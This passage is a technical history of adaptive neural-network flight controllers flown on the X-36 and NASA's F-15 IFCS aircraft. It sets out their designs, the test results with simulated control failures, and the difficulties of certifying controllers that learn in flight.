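The US Air Force had already flown an indirect adaptive controller for damaged aircraft on an F-16 in 1995. The software estimated the effectiveness of the control surfaces by least squares and recomputed the control law from the estimates. Doman, Oppenheimer and Bolender (2006), in *Progress in Guidance and Control Research for Space Access and Hypersonic Vehicles*, judge that the controller achieved its main aim of reducing the effect of failures on the pilot's ability to control the aircraft.

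The Air Force's next programme, RESTORE, dealt with fighters that have no tail. Leaving off the tail reduces weight and drag and makes an aircraft harder to detect by radar. It also removes the fin that keeps the nose pointing into the airflow and the rudder that turns it, so the wing surfaces have to do several jobs at once. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin was developing control algorithms under RESTORE for its own tailless design. Boeing, working with Calise, chose the network-augmented inversion.

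*Direct adaptive reconfigurable flight control for a tailless advanced fighter aircraft* (Wise, Brinker and colleagues, 1999) describes how Boeing adapted the method to an aircraft with many control surfaces. The inversion and the network determine the turning moments the aircraft needs. A separate stage, called control allocation, divides those moments among the surfaces. If the surfaces cannot produce them all, this stage gives priority to the most critical axes. It can also choose combinations of surfaces that reduce the load on the structure.

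Allocation works better with information about which surface has failed. In the roll example, the network compensates for a jammed aileron without identifying it, and the controller keeps sending commands to both ailerons. This is harmless if the ailerons affect only roll. But if the working aileron also turns the nose, a different combination of surfaces might produce the same roll while turning the nose less. Boeing therefore added parameter identification, which estimates the aircraft's stability and the effectiveness of its controls. Both allocation and the software that limits the pilot's commands use these estimates.

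The result is mainly a direct adaptive controller with an indirect part added. Calise and Rysdyk argue for this division because the network reacts immediately to the tracking error and keeps the aircraft flyable. Identification can therefore take longer, and it need only improve the use of the remaining surfaces. However, engineers then have two learning processes to check. An error in the identified effectiveness changes how the allocation distributes commands, which changes the inversion error that the network is learning.

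Wise, Brinker and colleagues compared their adaptive controller with dynamic inversion alone on a simulated tailless fighter, introducing failures and damage without giving the controllers prior information about them. The comparison isolates the effect of adaptation, which Boeing's engineers reported was effective. The simulation covers only the damage effects included in the model.

### The X-36

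The X-36 was well suited to flight-testing the idea. McDonnell Douglas, which became part of Boeing in 1997, built two of them with NASA as 28-percent-scale versions of a possible future fighter. According to NASA's *X-36 Tailless Fighter Agility Research Aircraft* (2002), each weighed about 1,250 pounds and had a wingspan of just over 10 feet. The pilot sat in a ground station and flew the aircraft using video from an onboard camera.

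A single failure on the X-36 could affect more than one axis because some of its control surfaces had more than one function. Norris described them in *Flight International* when the aircraft made its public debut. The two outer sections on the trailing edge of each wing could move as ordinary ailerons, or split open so that their drag pulled the wing back and turned the nose. A jammed outer section could therefore disturb both roll and yaw. An inner section controlled pitch and roll, large foreplanes ahead of the wing helped to push the nose down, and a movable nozzle turned the engine exhaust for additional yaw control. The aircraft had several ways of producing the same motion, and its designers intended it to remain flyable if the nozzle locked.

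The X-36 was unstable in both pitch and yaw, and its flight control computer had only one channel. According to *Flight Testing the X-36*, by Walker, Boeing's test pilot on the programme, the engineers limited the airspeed so that the structure would probably survive if the controls failed and the aircraft swung out of control. A parachute could then lower it to the ground at 14 feet per second. The team also had a second airframe in case they lost the first. Walker disliked hearing the X-36 called expendable, because he could accept a crash caused by the lack of backup systems but not one caused by poor preparation.

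The original X-36 programme did not involve adaptive control. The aircraft made 31 flights between 17 May and 12 November 1997, totalling 15 hours and 38 minutes, and used four versions of its conventional software. With all the control surfaces working, Walker rated an early version 4 for capturing a pitch angle and 3 for capturing a bank angle on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. After engineers improved the control laws using data from those flights, the ratings reached Level 1, the satisfactory range, in every axis.

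### Two flights in December 1998

The Air Force Research Laboratory then contracted Boeing to fly the RESTORE software on the X-36. The X-36 made two flights in December 1998 with the adaptive software running alongside the original control laws, and the team simulated several control-surface failures in flight. According to NASA's fact sheet, the software "correctly compensated for the failure" each time, and the aircraft remained safe to fly in its degraded condition.

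An online-learning network had influenced the controls of an unstable aircraft in flight without causing its loss. This was a real achievement and far from assured, because Calise and Rysdyk's simulations had shown that a few hundredths of a second of actuator lag could make an unmodified learning law unstable.

The network's share of the success is harder to determine. NASA's short account does not list which control surfaces the team made fail, the angles at which they stuck or the pilot's ratings afterwards, and it mentions no flight in which the pilot faced the same failures with the network switched off. The fixed gains in the conventional feedback or the spare control surfaces may account for some of the success. The evidence for the network's own contribution comes mainly from the simulation study by Wise, Brinker and colleagues, which included a comparison without adaptation.

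Two flights are also a small sample. X-36 research flights usually lasted 35 to 45 minutes, so the two probably totaled about an hour and a half. Even ten successes in ten trials would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a controller that fails about one time in four. That calculation assumes the trials are a random sample of all the failures that might occur, but the team chose its failures in advance and could prepare for them.

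The failures were simulated on an intact aircraft, so the flights did not test the effects of physical damage. A control surface that no longer follows commands changes how the aircraft responds to its controls, but a missing piece of wing also changes its lift, drag, balance and natural stability. The flights also did not cover high speeds. NASA gives 206 knots as the top of the X-36's speed range, far below the speeds just under the speed of sound, where aerodynamic characteristics change sharply. Because the pilot was on the ground, the flights did not show how a pilot on board would react to the motion while the network was still adapting.

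By 1998, according to Calise and Rysdyk, the progress of RESTORE had led Boeing to start another programme, the Robust Adaptive Controller Experiment, which aimed to develop a neural-network controller for all its aircraft, helicopters, missiles and munitions. The first aircraft considered were the F-18 fighter, the C-17 transport and unmanned vehicles. Related designs later flew on the F-15 and in guided bombs.

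Six months after the X-36 flights, Boeing control engineers Wise, Sedwick and Ikeda (1999) wrote in *Nonlinear Control Of Fighter Aircraft* that production aircraft would require tools to assess the stability margins of such controllers, which the flights could not provide. Standard analysis examines an aircraft in steady flight with its characteristics held constant, so it leaves out the period in which the controller is changing. Their method represents a reconfiguring controller as a gain-scheduled one with varying parameters, and they applied it to a model of a tailless fighter with battle damage. The method can cover the transition, but only if engineers supply a model of how the aircraft and the gains vary. Engineers can do this for damage they have chosen themselves, but for an online-learning network after unforeseen damage, they would have to predict both the damage and how the network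 would learn.

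## How does a network trained on the ground differ from one that learns in flight?

NASA's first neural-network controller for an F-15 flew in 1999. Engineers had trained its network on wind-tunnel data and fixed the weights before flight, so no one had to predict what it would learn in the air. In 2003 NASA flew the same aircraft with a second network that learned corrections to the first during flight. Comparing the two makes it possible to separate the certification problems that come with any neural network from those that come with learning in flight.

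### Gains from derivatives

The aircraft was the F-15 ACTIVE, an early F-15 that had canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. Its experimental controller worked from stability and control derivatives. A stability derivative is the amount by which a force or turning moment changes when the aircraft's motion, or its angle to the airflow, changes by one unit. A control derivative is the change for each degree of movement of a control surface. In simplified notation, the equation for pitch is

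pitching moment = *m*₀ + *m*₁*α* + *m*₂*q* + *m*₃*h* + *m*₄*c*

where *α* is the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), *q* is the pitch rate, and *h* and *c* are the deflections of the horizontal tail and the canards. The stability derivatives are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the control derivatives are *m*₃ and *m*₄. If *m*₁ is negative, a gust that raises the nose also creates a moment that lowers it again. The canards made *m*₁ positive below the speed of sound, so the aircraft was unstable there without its controller. Similar equations for roll, yaw and the forces bring the total to 26 derivatives.

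The pre-trained network calculated all 26 from the Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip and control surface positions. It did the job of a large set of aerodynamic tables but needed relatively little memory, according to Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*.

The controller then turned the derivatives into gains by solving a Riccati equation, which finds the gain that best balances small errors against small control movements. Suppose a disturbance *x* grows at the rate *ax* when left alone, and a deflection *u* adds *bu* to that rate. If engineers give *x*² and *u*² equal weight, the equation is

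2*aP* − *b*²*P*² + 1 = 0

and the gain is *k* = *bP*, using the positive solution for *P*. With *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 1, *P* is 2 and so is the gain. The controller applies *u* = −2*x*, and the disturbance dies away at a rate of 1.25 per second.

The answer is only as accurate as the derivatives. If the true value of *a* is 1.75, the same gain leaves a decay rate of 0.25, so the disturbance lasts five times as long. If *a* is above 2, the disturbance grows. The F-15's controller repeatedly solved a larger version of this equation during flight, with matrices in place of *a* and *b*.

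The 1999 controller was not adaptive. The same readings always produced the same derivatives and gains, as with a gain schedule. Flight International reported at the time that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second, but the weights never changed, so that figure probably describes how often the computer recalculated.

### Fifteen flights and a wrong nozzle

The team first ran the network passively, recording its output while the conventional system flew the aircraft. It then connected the network to the experimental controller, and the pilot could switch back to the conventional system at any time. The team made 15 flights over four weeks, the last on 23 April 1999. Pilots made pitch and roll doublets (a stick movement one way and then the other) and varied the angle of attack and sideslip. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) gives the speed range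 as roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.9 at 15,000 feet and Mach 0.85 to 1.4 at 35,000 feet.

The aircraft followed roll commands very closely. Pilots found the overall handling similar to that of the conventional controller or slightly better, but pitch was worse. The nose overshot, and some pilots called it "a bit sloppy".

The cause was the network's training data, which described the aerodynamics of an F-15 with rectangular engine nozzles, while this aircraft had round ones. According to Williams-Hayes, nobody realised this until the flights were over. NASA's summary in Tech Briefs lists Level 1 handling among the objectives the flights attained, but Williams-Hayes's later analysis of a pitch manoeuvre with the same network predicted only Level 2.

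Testing the network against its training data would not have found the mistake, because the network had learned the data correctly. In the FAA's terms, this was a failure of validation. A lookup table built from the same data would have had the same fault.

### Estimating the real aircraft

When NASA restarted the programme in 2001, the team chose not to retrain the network. The existing nozzle error let them test whether new software could detect in flight that the stored derivatives were wrong. They called the enlarged system Generation I. It is an indirect adaptive system because its gains come from estimates of the aircraft's characteristics. *Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) classifies it correctly, but NASA's fact sheet labels it "direct adaptive".

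The first addition was parameter identification, which *Real-Time Stability and Control Derivative Extraction From F-15 Flight Data* (Smith, Moes and Morelli, 2003) describes. The software calculates the forces and moments on the aircraft from its measured motion and estimated weight. It then uses least squares to find the derivatives that best explain them, given the recorded angles and surface positions. It fits the data at 36 frequencies between 0.1 and 1.5 cycles per second, which excludes most structural vibration and sensor noise.

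The fit uses only the last ten seconds of data. Older data would distort the fit because the derivatives change with speed, and *m*₁ changes sign near Mach 1. A shorter window would reveal a failure sooner but contain less information. For the first ten seconds after a sudden failure, the window contains data from both before and after it.

Ordinary flying also provides too little information for the software to learn from, because the conventional controller moves several surfaces together and their effects are hard to tell apart. Moes, Smith and Morelli (2003), in *Flight Investigation of Prescribed Simultaneous Independent Surface Excitations for Real-Time Parameter Identification*, found that the ailerons and the differential movement of the tail were 100 percent correlated, and the rudder and differential canard 99 percent. If one degree of aileron always comes with one degree of tail,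 and together they produce a rolling moment of 5 units, the data fit contributions of 3 and 2 as well as 4 and 1.

To work around this, the team estimated only 13 derivatives and took the other 13 from the pre-trained network. In the example, if the true split is 3 + 2 but the network supplies 4 for the aileron, the software will estimate 1 for the tail. The total is still right, so Hageman and colleagues considered the result acceptable for coordinated commands. But if the aileron jams and the tail has to work alone, the controller's estimate of the tail's effect will be half the true value. Smith and colleagues saw this kind of error in flight data at Mach 0.75. Their estimate of *m*₁ was off until they replaced two of the network's fixed values with values estimated from the flight.

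An automatic manoeuvre avoids the problem by moving every surface at once for 15 seconds, each at its own frequencies. Moes and colleagues used it to get excellent estimates in pitch, which settled after about five seconds. Their estimates in roll and yaw were inadequate, which they blame on signals that were weak relative to the noise.

Some estimates would be poor, so the software tested them to select which ones the learning network should use. It checked the estimated error, both in absolute terms and relative to the derivative, and whether the aircraft had moved enough to provide information. A counter running from 0 to 5 rose by one for each pass and fell by three for each failure, and an estimate needed a count of at least three. Smith and colleagues judged these tests "marginally successful". On a series of doublets at Mach 0.9, the tests rejected some estimates that were probably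 accurate. They also accepted a wide range of values for the yawing effect of the tail, which cannot all have been right.

### Storing the differences

Parameter identification retains nothing for longer than ten seconds. The second addition, a network called a dynamic cell structure, gives the system a long-term memory. It stores the difference between each accepted estimate and the pre-trained value, along with the flight condition at which it occurred. The controller can then add the stored difference to the pre-trained value whenever the aircraft returns to a similar condition.

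The memory consists of nodes and the edges that link neighbouring nodes. Each node represents a flight condition and holds corrections for it. A new estimate adjusts the nearest node and its neighbours. If the remaining error is too large, the network adds a node. Engineers usually gave Mach number the most influence over which nodes counted as near, followed by angle of attack. They split the memory into five networks, one for each force or moment, because a single large one trained slowly and let errors in one axis affect another.

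Hageman and colleagues tested the whole system with a pilot in a simulator. They changed *m*₁ without changing the pre-trained network, and the simulated aircraft stopped following its pitch commands accurately. They then switched on learning, and the pilot made one doublet each in pitch, roll and yaw. On the next pitch doublet, the aircraft followed the command better than it had before the change, because the software had also corrected the old nozzle error.

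Generation I flew on the F-15 in the summer of 2003, with the controller still using the pre-trained values. The computer recorded the corrections the network learned in flight and transmitted them to the ground, but did not apply them to the controls. No in-flight learning had yet affected the aircraft's controls when the project's manager, in an announcement carried by SpaceNews, called the work a step toward "learning, thinking, aircraft".

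Williams-Hayes compared the corrections from two automatic manoeuvres at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet:

| Derivative | Correction, first manoeuvre | Correction, second manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Pitching moment per degree of angle of attack | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| Pitching moment per degree of tail deflection | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Vertical force per degree of angle of attack | 0.0017 | 0.0030 |
| Vertical force per degree of tail deflection | −0.0012 | −0.0006 |

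The two moment corrections were repeatable, and the first changed the pre-trained value by more than half. The force corrections differed by about a factor of two, but they were small compared with the values they corrected. When Williams-Hayes put the first manoeuvre's corrections into a simulation, it responded more like the real aircraft, and predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1.

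This is good evidence that the software found a real error in pitch, but weaker evidence that the complete system would have worked, because the corrections did not affect the aircraft producing the data. Once learned values change the gains, the aircraft moves differently, and the next estimates come from that different motion. NASA first let an online-learning network act on the F-15's controls with a later design, Generation II.

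### Checking fixed weights

Engineers on the ground can feed a pre-trained network any combination of readings and get the output it would give in the air. They can also put the weights under configuration control, which means recording which version is on the aircraft and repeating the checks after any change.

Engineers still can't test every input. Twenty values each of Mach number, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip make 160,000 combinations, which a computer can run quickly. Adding six control-surface positions, also with twenty values each, raises the total to about ten trillion. A network can also produce bad outputs between tested points, because its curve may bulge there instead of following a straight line, as a simple lookup table does between neighbouring entries.

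*Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) deals with fixed networks that replace lookup tables. It uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how steeply a function can change. Suppose an output can change by at most 0.02 for each 0.1 change in Mach number, and engineers test it at every 0.1. Every untested Mach number is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the output there is within 0.01 of a tested value. With several inputs the calculation is longer, but it still gives guaranteed limits without testing every combination. When the paper appeared, the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on the method.

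These limits apply only within the range that engineers analysed. Outside the range of the training data, the output is not guaranteed to be meaningful, although conventional code can reject readings from outside that range. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the weights bear little resemblance to the physics they represent. A reviewer cannot trace a weight to a wind-tunnel measurement, as they can with a table entry. The training data therefore have to contain all the intended behaviour, and someone has to check that they describe the right aircraft. Both tasks are hard, but engineers can finish them before take-off.

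### When the flight becomes an input

With Generation I, the output depends on both the current readings and what the dynamic cell structure has stored from earlier manoeuvres. To avoid leaving untrained nodes at zero, the team had the network copy the first valid correction for each derivative to every node. If the first valid estimate comes from a manoeuvre at Mach 0.75, it also sets the initial correction for Mach 1.2. If it comes from Mach 1.2 instead, the network starts with a different correction and keeps it for any condition the aircraft has not flown since.

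Testing a grid of readings no longer covers every case when the network learns in flight. If a flight includes 20 manoeuvres, and each either passes or fails the confidence tests, there are more than a million possible learning histories, before counting the order of the manoeuvres or the values learned.

Configuration control also covers less of a network that learns in flight. Engineers can freeze the learning code, but the gains also depend on stored corrections, which change after take-off. The software flying an hour later therefore differs from the software that passed the ground tests, even though the code is the same. Hageman and colleagues could reset the memory between runs, restore a saved version or let learning continue. Resetting the memory limits its history to one flight. Restoring a saved version and switching off learning produces a fixed network that engineers can test,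 but that network can't respond to new damage.

### Why "non-deterministic" is the wrong word

A system is deterministic if its starting state and sequence of inputs fully determine what it does. The learning steps that Hageman and colleagues describe involve no random choices, so engineers who start from the same saved memory and replay the same sensor recording should get the same nodes, corrections and outputs every time. NASA's fact sheet lists a way to check "non-deterministic neural net software" among the project's objectives, and many people have used "non-deterministic" for learning controllers, but the term misidentifies the problem.

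Real non-determinism in flight computers has other causes. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a program whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Small differences in timing can change which part reads or writes first, and sometimes the result. This can happen in software that doesn't learn, and careful design can keep it from affecting the output. Because the term "non-determinism" is easily misunderstood, Wilkinson and colleagues stopped using it and asked instead whether engineers can understand, predict and verify the effect of adaptation.

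Generation I poses a difficulty because no two flights give the network the same history. Turbulence and sensor noise differ even if the pilot repeats every stick movement. Small differences can have lasting effects. For example, if noise makes one estimate fail when the counter is at three, the count drops to zero. The network may then miss a correction it would otherwise have stored, and later gains will differ.

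Determinism is still useful after an incident, because investigators with a complete recording could replay it and find out what the network had learned and when. Before a flight, engineers can replay only the histories they have recorded or thought to simulate.

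## What did a learning network do for an F-15 with a simulated failure?

In early 2006 NASA flew the same F-15, designated NF-15B, with the Generation II learning network connected to its controls. Engineers could make the aircraft behave as if part of it had failed, and pilots flew it with these simulated failures, first with learning off and then with it on. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, 2006) states that the team aimed to improve the aircraft's handling under failure by one full level, for example from Level 2 to Level 1.

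### The Generation II controller

Generation II was a direct adaptive controller. Unlike Generation I, it did not estimate the aircraft's derivatives, and it received no information about what had failed. In pitch and roll it followed Calise and Rysdyk's design, which combines a reference model, dynamic inversion, conventional feedback and a learning network.

The engineers had planned to use dynamic inversion in yaw as well. The inversion mixes in some yaw control to produce a clean roll, and it calculates the amount from a model of the undamaged aircraft. With a failure on one side, this mixing worsened the aircraft's unwanted motions, and learning did not fix them. The team replaced the yaw inversion with a conventional yaw controller and kept a network to adjust it.

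Each of the three networks was a plain weighted sum of its inputs. The designers left out the products of inputs that Calise and Rysdyk had used, because fewer weights learn faster and with smaller transients. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, list the seven inputs of the pitch network:

- the pitch command, which is the reference model's acceleration plus the feedback correction
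- the pitch error
- the pitch error accumulated over time
- the roll command
- the yaw command
- the angle of attack
- a constant

The roll network had six inputs of the same kind, without the angle of attack. The yaw network had ten, including the pilot's stick and pedal movements, the bank angle and its own output. The pitch network received roll information and the roll network received pitch information, so each could counteract motion that the other axis caused.

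The computer updated every weight 80 times a second, using the same kind of law as Calise and Rysdyk. The learning signal combined the current and accumulated tracking errors, and an error-modification term, the counterpart of their *μ* term, restrained the growth of the weights.

The network's weights did not change when errors were small enough to fall within a dead zone. To set its limits, engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in the simulator with a healthy aircraft and chose thresholds at 120 percent of the errors they recorded. They also capped the size of the weights for the first flights.

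An early version of the controller had fixed gains so high that, in simulation, it handled the failures with only minor help from the network. But gains that high risked exciting vibrations in the airframe, so the engineers lowered them. Part of what the network did in flight was therefore to make up for the lower gains.

### An aircraft made less stable in pitch

The F-15 was unstable if its canards stayed still, so the flight software moved them as the angle of attack changed. To simulate damage, the engineers multiplied this movement by a number. At 1 the canards behaved normally, at 0 they stopped responding, and at −0.5 they moved half as far as usual in the opposite direction.

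Two pilots flew the aircraft at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. In formation flight, they moved quickly back into position beside an F-18 (gross acquisition) and then held that position closely (fine tracking). In a second task, they followed an F-18 at a distance of 1,000 to 1,500 feet through a 3g turn. Good fine tracking meant keeping the gunsight within about 5 to 8 feet of the aiming point three-quarters of the time.

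The table gives their Cooper-Harper ratings for a multiplier of −0.5, with gross acquisition before the slash and fine tracking after it. Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3.

| Pilot and task | No failure | Failure, learning off | Failure, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, formation | 2 / 2 | 2.5 / 3 | 2 / 2 |
| A, 3g turn | 2 / 2 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| B, formation | 2.5 / 1.5 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
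| B, 3g turn, pitch | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
| B, 3g turn, sideways | 4.5 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 6 / 4 |

Learning helped in pitch, although Pilot B found gross acquisition in formation slightly worse. It also reduced Pilot A's tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging. But Pilot B's sideways control in the turn got worse. The gains were modest partly because the failure was modest too, with most ratings staying in Level 1 even with learning off, so the network had little to improve.

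The team later flew larger failures. Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports multipliers down to −1.75 without learning and −1.5 with it. An aircraft this unstable needs a minimum amount of feedback gain to hold its nose steady, so the relevant gain margin is how far the gain could fall before control was lost. Converted from decibels to percentages, his results are:

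| Canard multiplier | Permitted fall in gain, learning off | Permitted fall in gain, learning on | Phase margin, learning off | Phase margin, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

These results are the programme's best evidence that learning helped. Learning kept the margins close to those of the mildest case as the failure grew, whereas without it they shrank steadily. It also brought the pitch response closer to the reference model, though still outside the range in which pilots cannot tell the two apart.

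The measurements describe the aircraft after the network had adapted. Before each one, the pilot flew a series of sharp stick inputs, full rolls and turns at 3g and 4g as the network's weights changed. Bosworth calculated the margins with the weights fixed at their average values during the last manoeuvre. The table therefore does not show how much margin the aircraft had in the first seconds after the failure. When Bosworth wrote, the pilots had not completed the formation and tracking tasks with these larger failures.

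The weights also failed to settle. In the last manoeuvre, a frequency sweep, the pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster, until no aircraft could keep up. The network treated the resulting lag as an error to correct. When the pilot repeated the sweep at a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The aircraft matched the reference model better, but the higher gain had reduced the margin against fast oscillations, and a resonance began to appear at about 2.4 cycles per second.

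The learning rule could not prevent this because the network had no measurement of stability margin. It would respond to a loss of margin only after oscillations had begun. Bosworth acknowledges that ordinary pilots would not fly such a sweep, but points out that a gust, a sudden evasive turn or an abrupt reaction to the failure might have a similar effect.

### A frozen stabilator

The F-15's stabilators are the two halves of its tailplane, each of which moves as a single piece. They move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help it roll. In the other simulated failure, software froze the left stabilator at its level-flight position, or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick then produced half the usual pitching moment, along with a strong roll. Without learning, a pitch command produced more roll rate than pitch rate.

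These are the fine-tracking ratings in formation flight. Both pilots gave the healthy aircraft a 2.

| Pilot | Stabilator position | Learning off | Learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | level-flight position | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| A | −2° | 3 | 2 |
| A | −4° | 3 | 3 |
| B | level-flight position | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| B | −2° | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| B | −4° | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

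Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without any help from the network. He gave the 5 early in the tests, and a fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try the failure with learning on. He found the same failure much easier on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues compare the early 5 to the later 3 he gave with learning on and count this as an improvement from Level 2 to Level 1, but by then he was also giving a 3 without learning.

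Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had adapted to the failure. A pilot flying in formation unconsciously moved the stick diagonally, so that a little roll command cancelled the roll caused by the failure. This also made learning harder for the network, because pitch and roll now rose and fell together in its data.

Learning improved some aspects of the aircraft's handling. Pilot A said that with the stabilator at −2 degrees, the aircraft no longer felt sluggish, and the measurements support this. The frequency at which the nose responded most strongly rose from 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and near that frequency the unwanted roll from a pitch command fell by about 30 percent.

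The network might have helped more if its weights had not been limited. To make up for losing half the pitching moment, the controller has to double its pitch command. The network could do much of this through its weight on that command, but the weight usually stopped at its limit of −0.5. Assuming that the command enters the network at full size, a weight of −0.5 raises the command by only half. That restores three-quarters of the intended response, and feedback has to supply the rest.

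Results in the 3g turn were no more consistent. With the stabilator at its level-flight position, Pilot A's rating for gross acquisition improved from 5 to 3, but his rating for fine tracking stayed at 4 and he noticed more tendency to oscillate. At −4 degrees, learning alone improved one of his ratings and worsened the other. After some practice manoeuvres to train the network, both were 3. Pilot B's pitch ratings at −2 degrees worsened from 2 and 2.5 without learning to 5 and 6 with it.

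### The source of the roll oscillation

Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from a pilot-induced oscillation in roll that had not occurred with learning off. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes ran a mathematical model of the aircraft with the weights fixed at their values from the end of each formation run. With the weights from the two bad runs, the model's roll response dropped sharply when the stick moved faster than about 0.7 cycles per second.

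Most of the effect came from one weight in the pitch network, which multiplied the roll command. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching that followed a sideways stick movement. When the engineers set it to zero in the model, the roll response became normal again but the pitching increased.

A second weight, in the roll network, could have removed the conflict. In the run at −4 degrees, this weight grew enough to offset the side effect and no oscillation occurred, but in the run at −2 degrees it stopped at −0.15. Changing it to −0.50 in the model restored a normal roll response, with no apparent drawback.

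The dead zone had stopped the roll network from learning. Formation flight is mainly a pitch task, and even during the oscillation the roll errors stayed below the threshold, so only the pitch network went on learning. The threshold was based on the errors of a healthy aircraft, and it had hidden a fault that learning itself had introduced. The engineers could lower the threshold, but then the networks would respond to more of the small errors that occur in normal flight.

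### What simulation had predicted

Before the flights, NASA reported notable improvements in handling in piloted simulations in a short project summary, *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*. Burken and colleagues had simulated both kinds of failure. With the canard multiplier at −0.5, the aircraft followed the commanded pitch rate very closely by the pilot's third input. With a stabilator jammed 4 degrees from its level-flight position, learning reduced the disturbance in vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 percent.

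The canard failure was milder in flight than in simulation, so there was less to correct. The stabilator predictions had a different weakness because Burken and colleagues used prerecorded stick movements, which stayed the same however the aircraft responded. These inputs allowed a fair comparison between controllers but could not reveal a pilot-induced oscillation, which requires a pilot reacting to the aircraft's motion.

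One standard formula for predicting pilots' ratings was also inaccurate. With the stabilator frozen at its level-flight position and learning off, it gave a Cooper-Harper rating of 8.4 from flight data and between 6.5 and 7.7 from simulator data, while the pilots' actual ratings ranged from 3 to 6. Another criterion correctly predicted a tendency to oscillate.

Bomben and colleagues found that pilots coped with the coupling between pitch and roll better than expected, so removing the tendency to oscillate may matter more than reducing the coupling for getting a damaged aircraft home. Because the pilots had worked up gradually from mild failures to severe ones, their ratings did not reflect a first encounter with a severe failure. The researchers recommend bringing in guest pilots who have flown only the severe cases. They also note that the usual aerodynamic models leave out much of the pitch-roll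 coupling that arises when control surfaces move in unusual combinations.

The 2006 findings come from two pilots, usually with one run for each failure and setting, so day-to-day variation could easily account for a difference of one rating point. The two ratings of 7 are harder to dismiss, because they can be explained from the network's recorded weights. On the healthy aircraft, learning did not make the handling worse. All the handling ratings come from a single altitude and speed. The engineers had chosen a second test point, at 25,000 feet and Mach 0.9, but did not fly it with learning on in that series, and they had dropped supersonic flight from the design.

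### The revised network

NASA then redesigned the networks. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009) trace much of the trouble in Generation II to the pitch and roll commands that entered the networks. These commands included the feedback correction, and the controller computed both that correction and the learning signal from the same tracking error.

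The update rule multiplies the input by the learning signal. If both are roughly proportional to an error *e*, their product is roughly proportional to *e*², which is positive whether the aircraft is above or below the command. The weight therefore tends to move only in the direction that raises the gain.

Delay made this worse. The network ran on a separate computer, and signals took four or five steps, about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between it and the flight computer. The delay produced tracking errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing. Eventually the high gain caused oscillations, which produced more errors and made the weight grow even faster. The large dead zones and the limits on the weights were meant to contain this growth, but they also blocked learning the aircraft needed.

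The revised version, Generation IIa, had five changes:

- **Inputs.** The networks now used measured motion and the reference models' outputs, without the feedback correction.
- **Dead zones.** One threshold for each axis replaced the 23 separate ones for individual inputs, which had let some weights learn while others in the same network stood still. In roll it was 2 degrees per second.
- **Yaw.** The yaw network learned from the error in sideslip angle instead of from the rudder command.
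- **Learning rate.** The adaptation gain fell during large manoeuvres. For a single input *x*, the normal gain *G* became *G*/(1 + *Rx*²), so with *R* = 1 an input of 3 cut it to a tenth.
- **Weight decay.** At each step the computer multiplied every weight by a number slightly below 1. A factor of 0.999, for example, would halve an unused weight in about nine seconds.

Decay removes unneeded weights, but under this formula it also shrinks useful ones whenever the error stays inside the dead zone. The aircraft may then have to deviate slightly from the reference model before the network restores them.

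The team compared the three options with the left stabilator frozen at its level-flight position, at about Mach 0.7 and 20,000 feet. In one test the pilot rolled from one bank angle to another:

| Controller | Largest roll-rate error | Average fine-tracking rating in formation |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | about 14° per second | 4 |
| Generation II | about the same or worse | 5 |
| Generation IIa | 7° per second | 3 |

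With this failure, the original network was slightly worse than no network, and the revised one was better than either. The halved roll error is firmer evidence than the pilot ratings, which are averages from an unstated number of runs. Burken, Hanson and colleagues say that a definitive pilot rating would need more data. All five changes were flown together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

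The revised network behaved much as the simulator predicted, at least when engineers knew what the pilot had done. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a test in which the recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements from one flight were fed into the simulation. The simulated aircraft motion and network output closely matched the flight, apart from a very small yaw signal. But engineers have no such recording before a flight, and much of what the predictions missed in 2006 was how the pilots reacted.

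The comparison also tested the revised network on a failure that NASA had already flown and analysed in detail, so its success there is weaker evidence that it could handle damage nobody has studied. Bomben and colleagues had raised this concern about the original design, which needed extensive tuning, often in the piloted simulator, to work well at all its intended speeds and altitudes. They wrote that this need for tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure."

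## How were experimental learning controllers cleared for flight?

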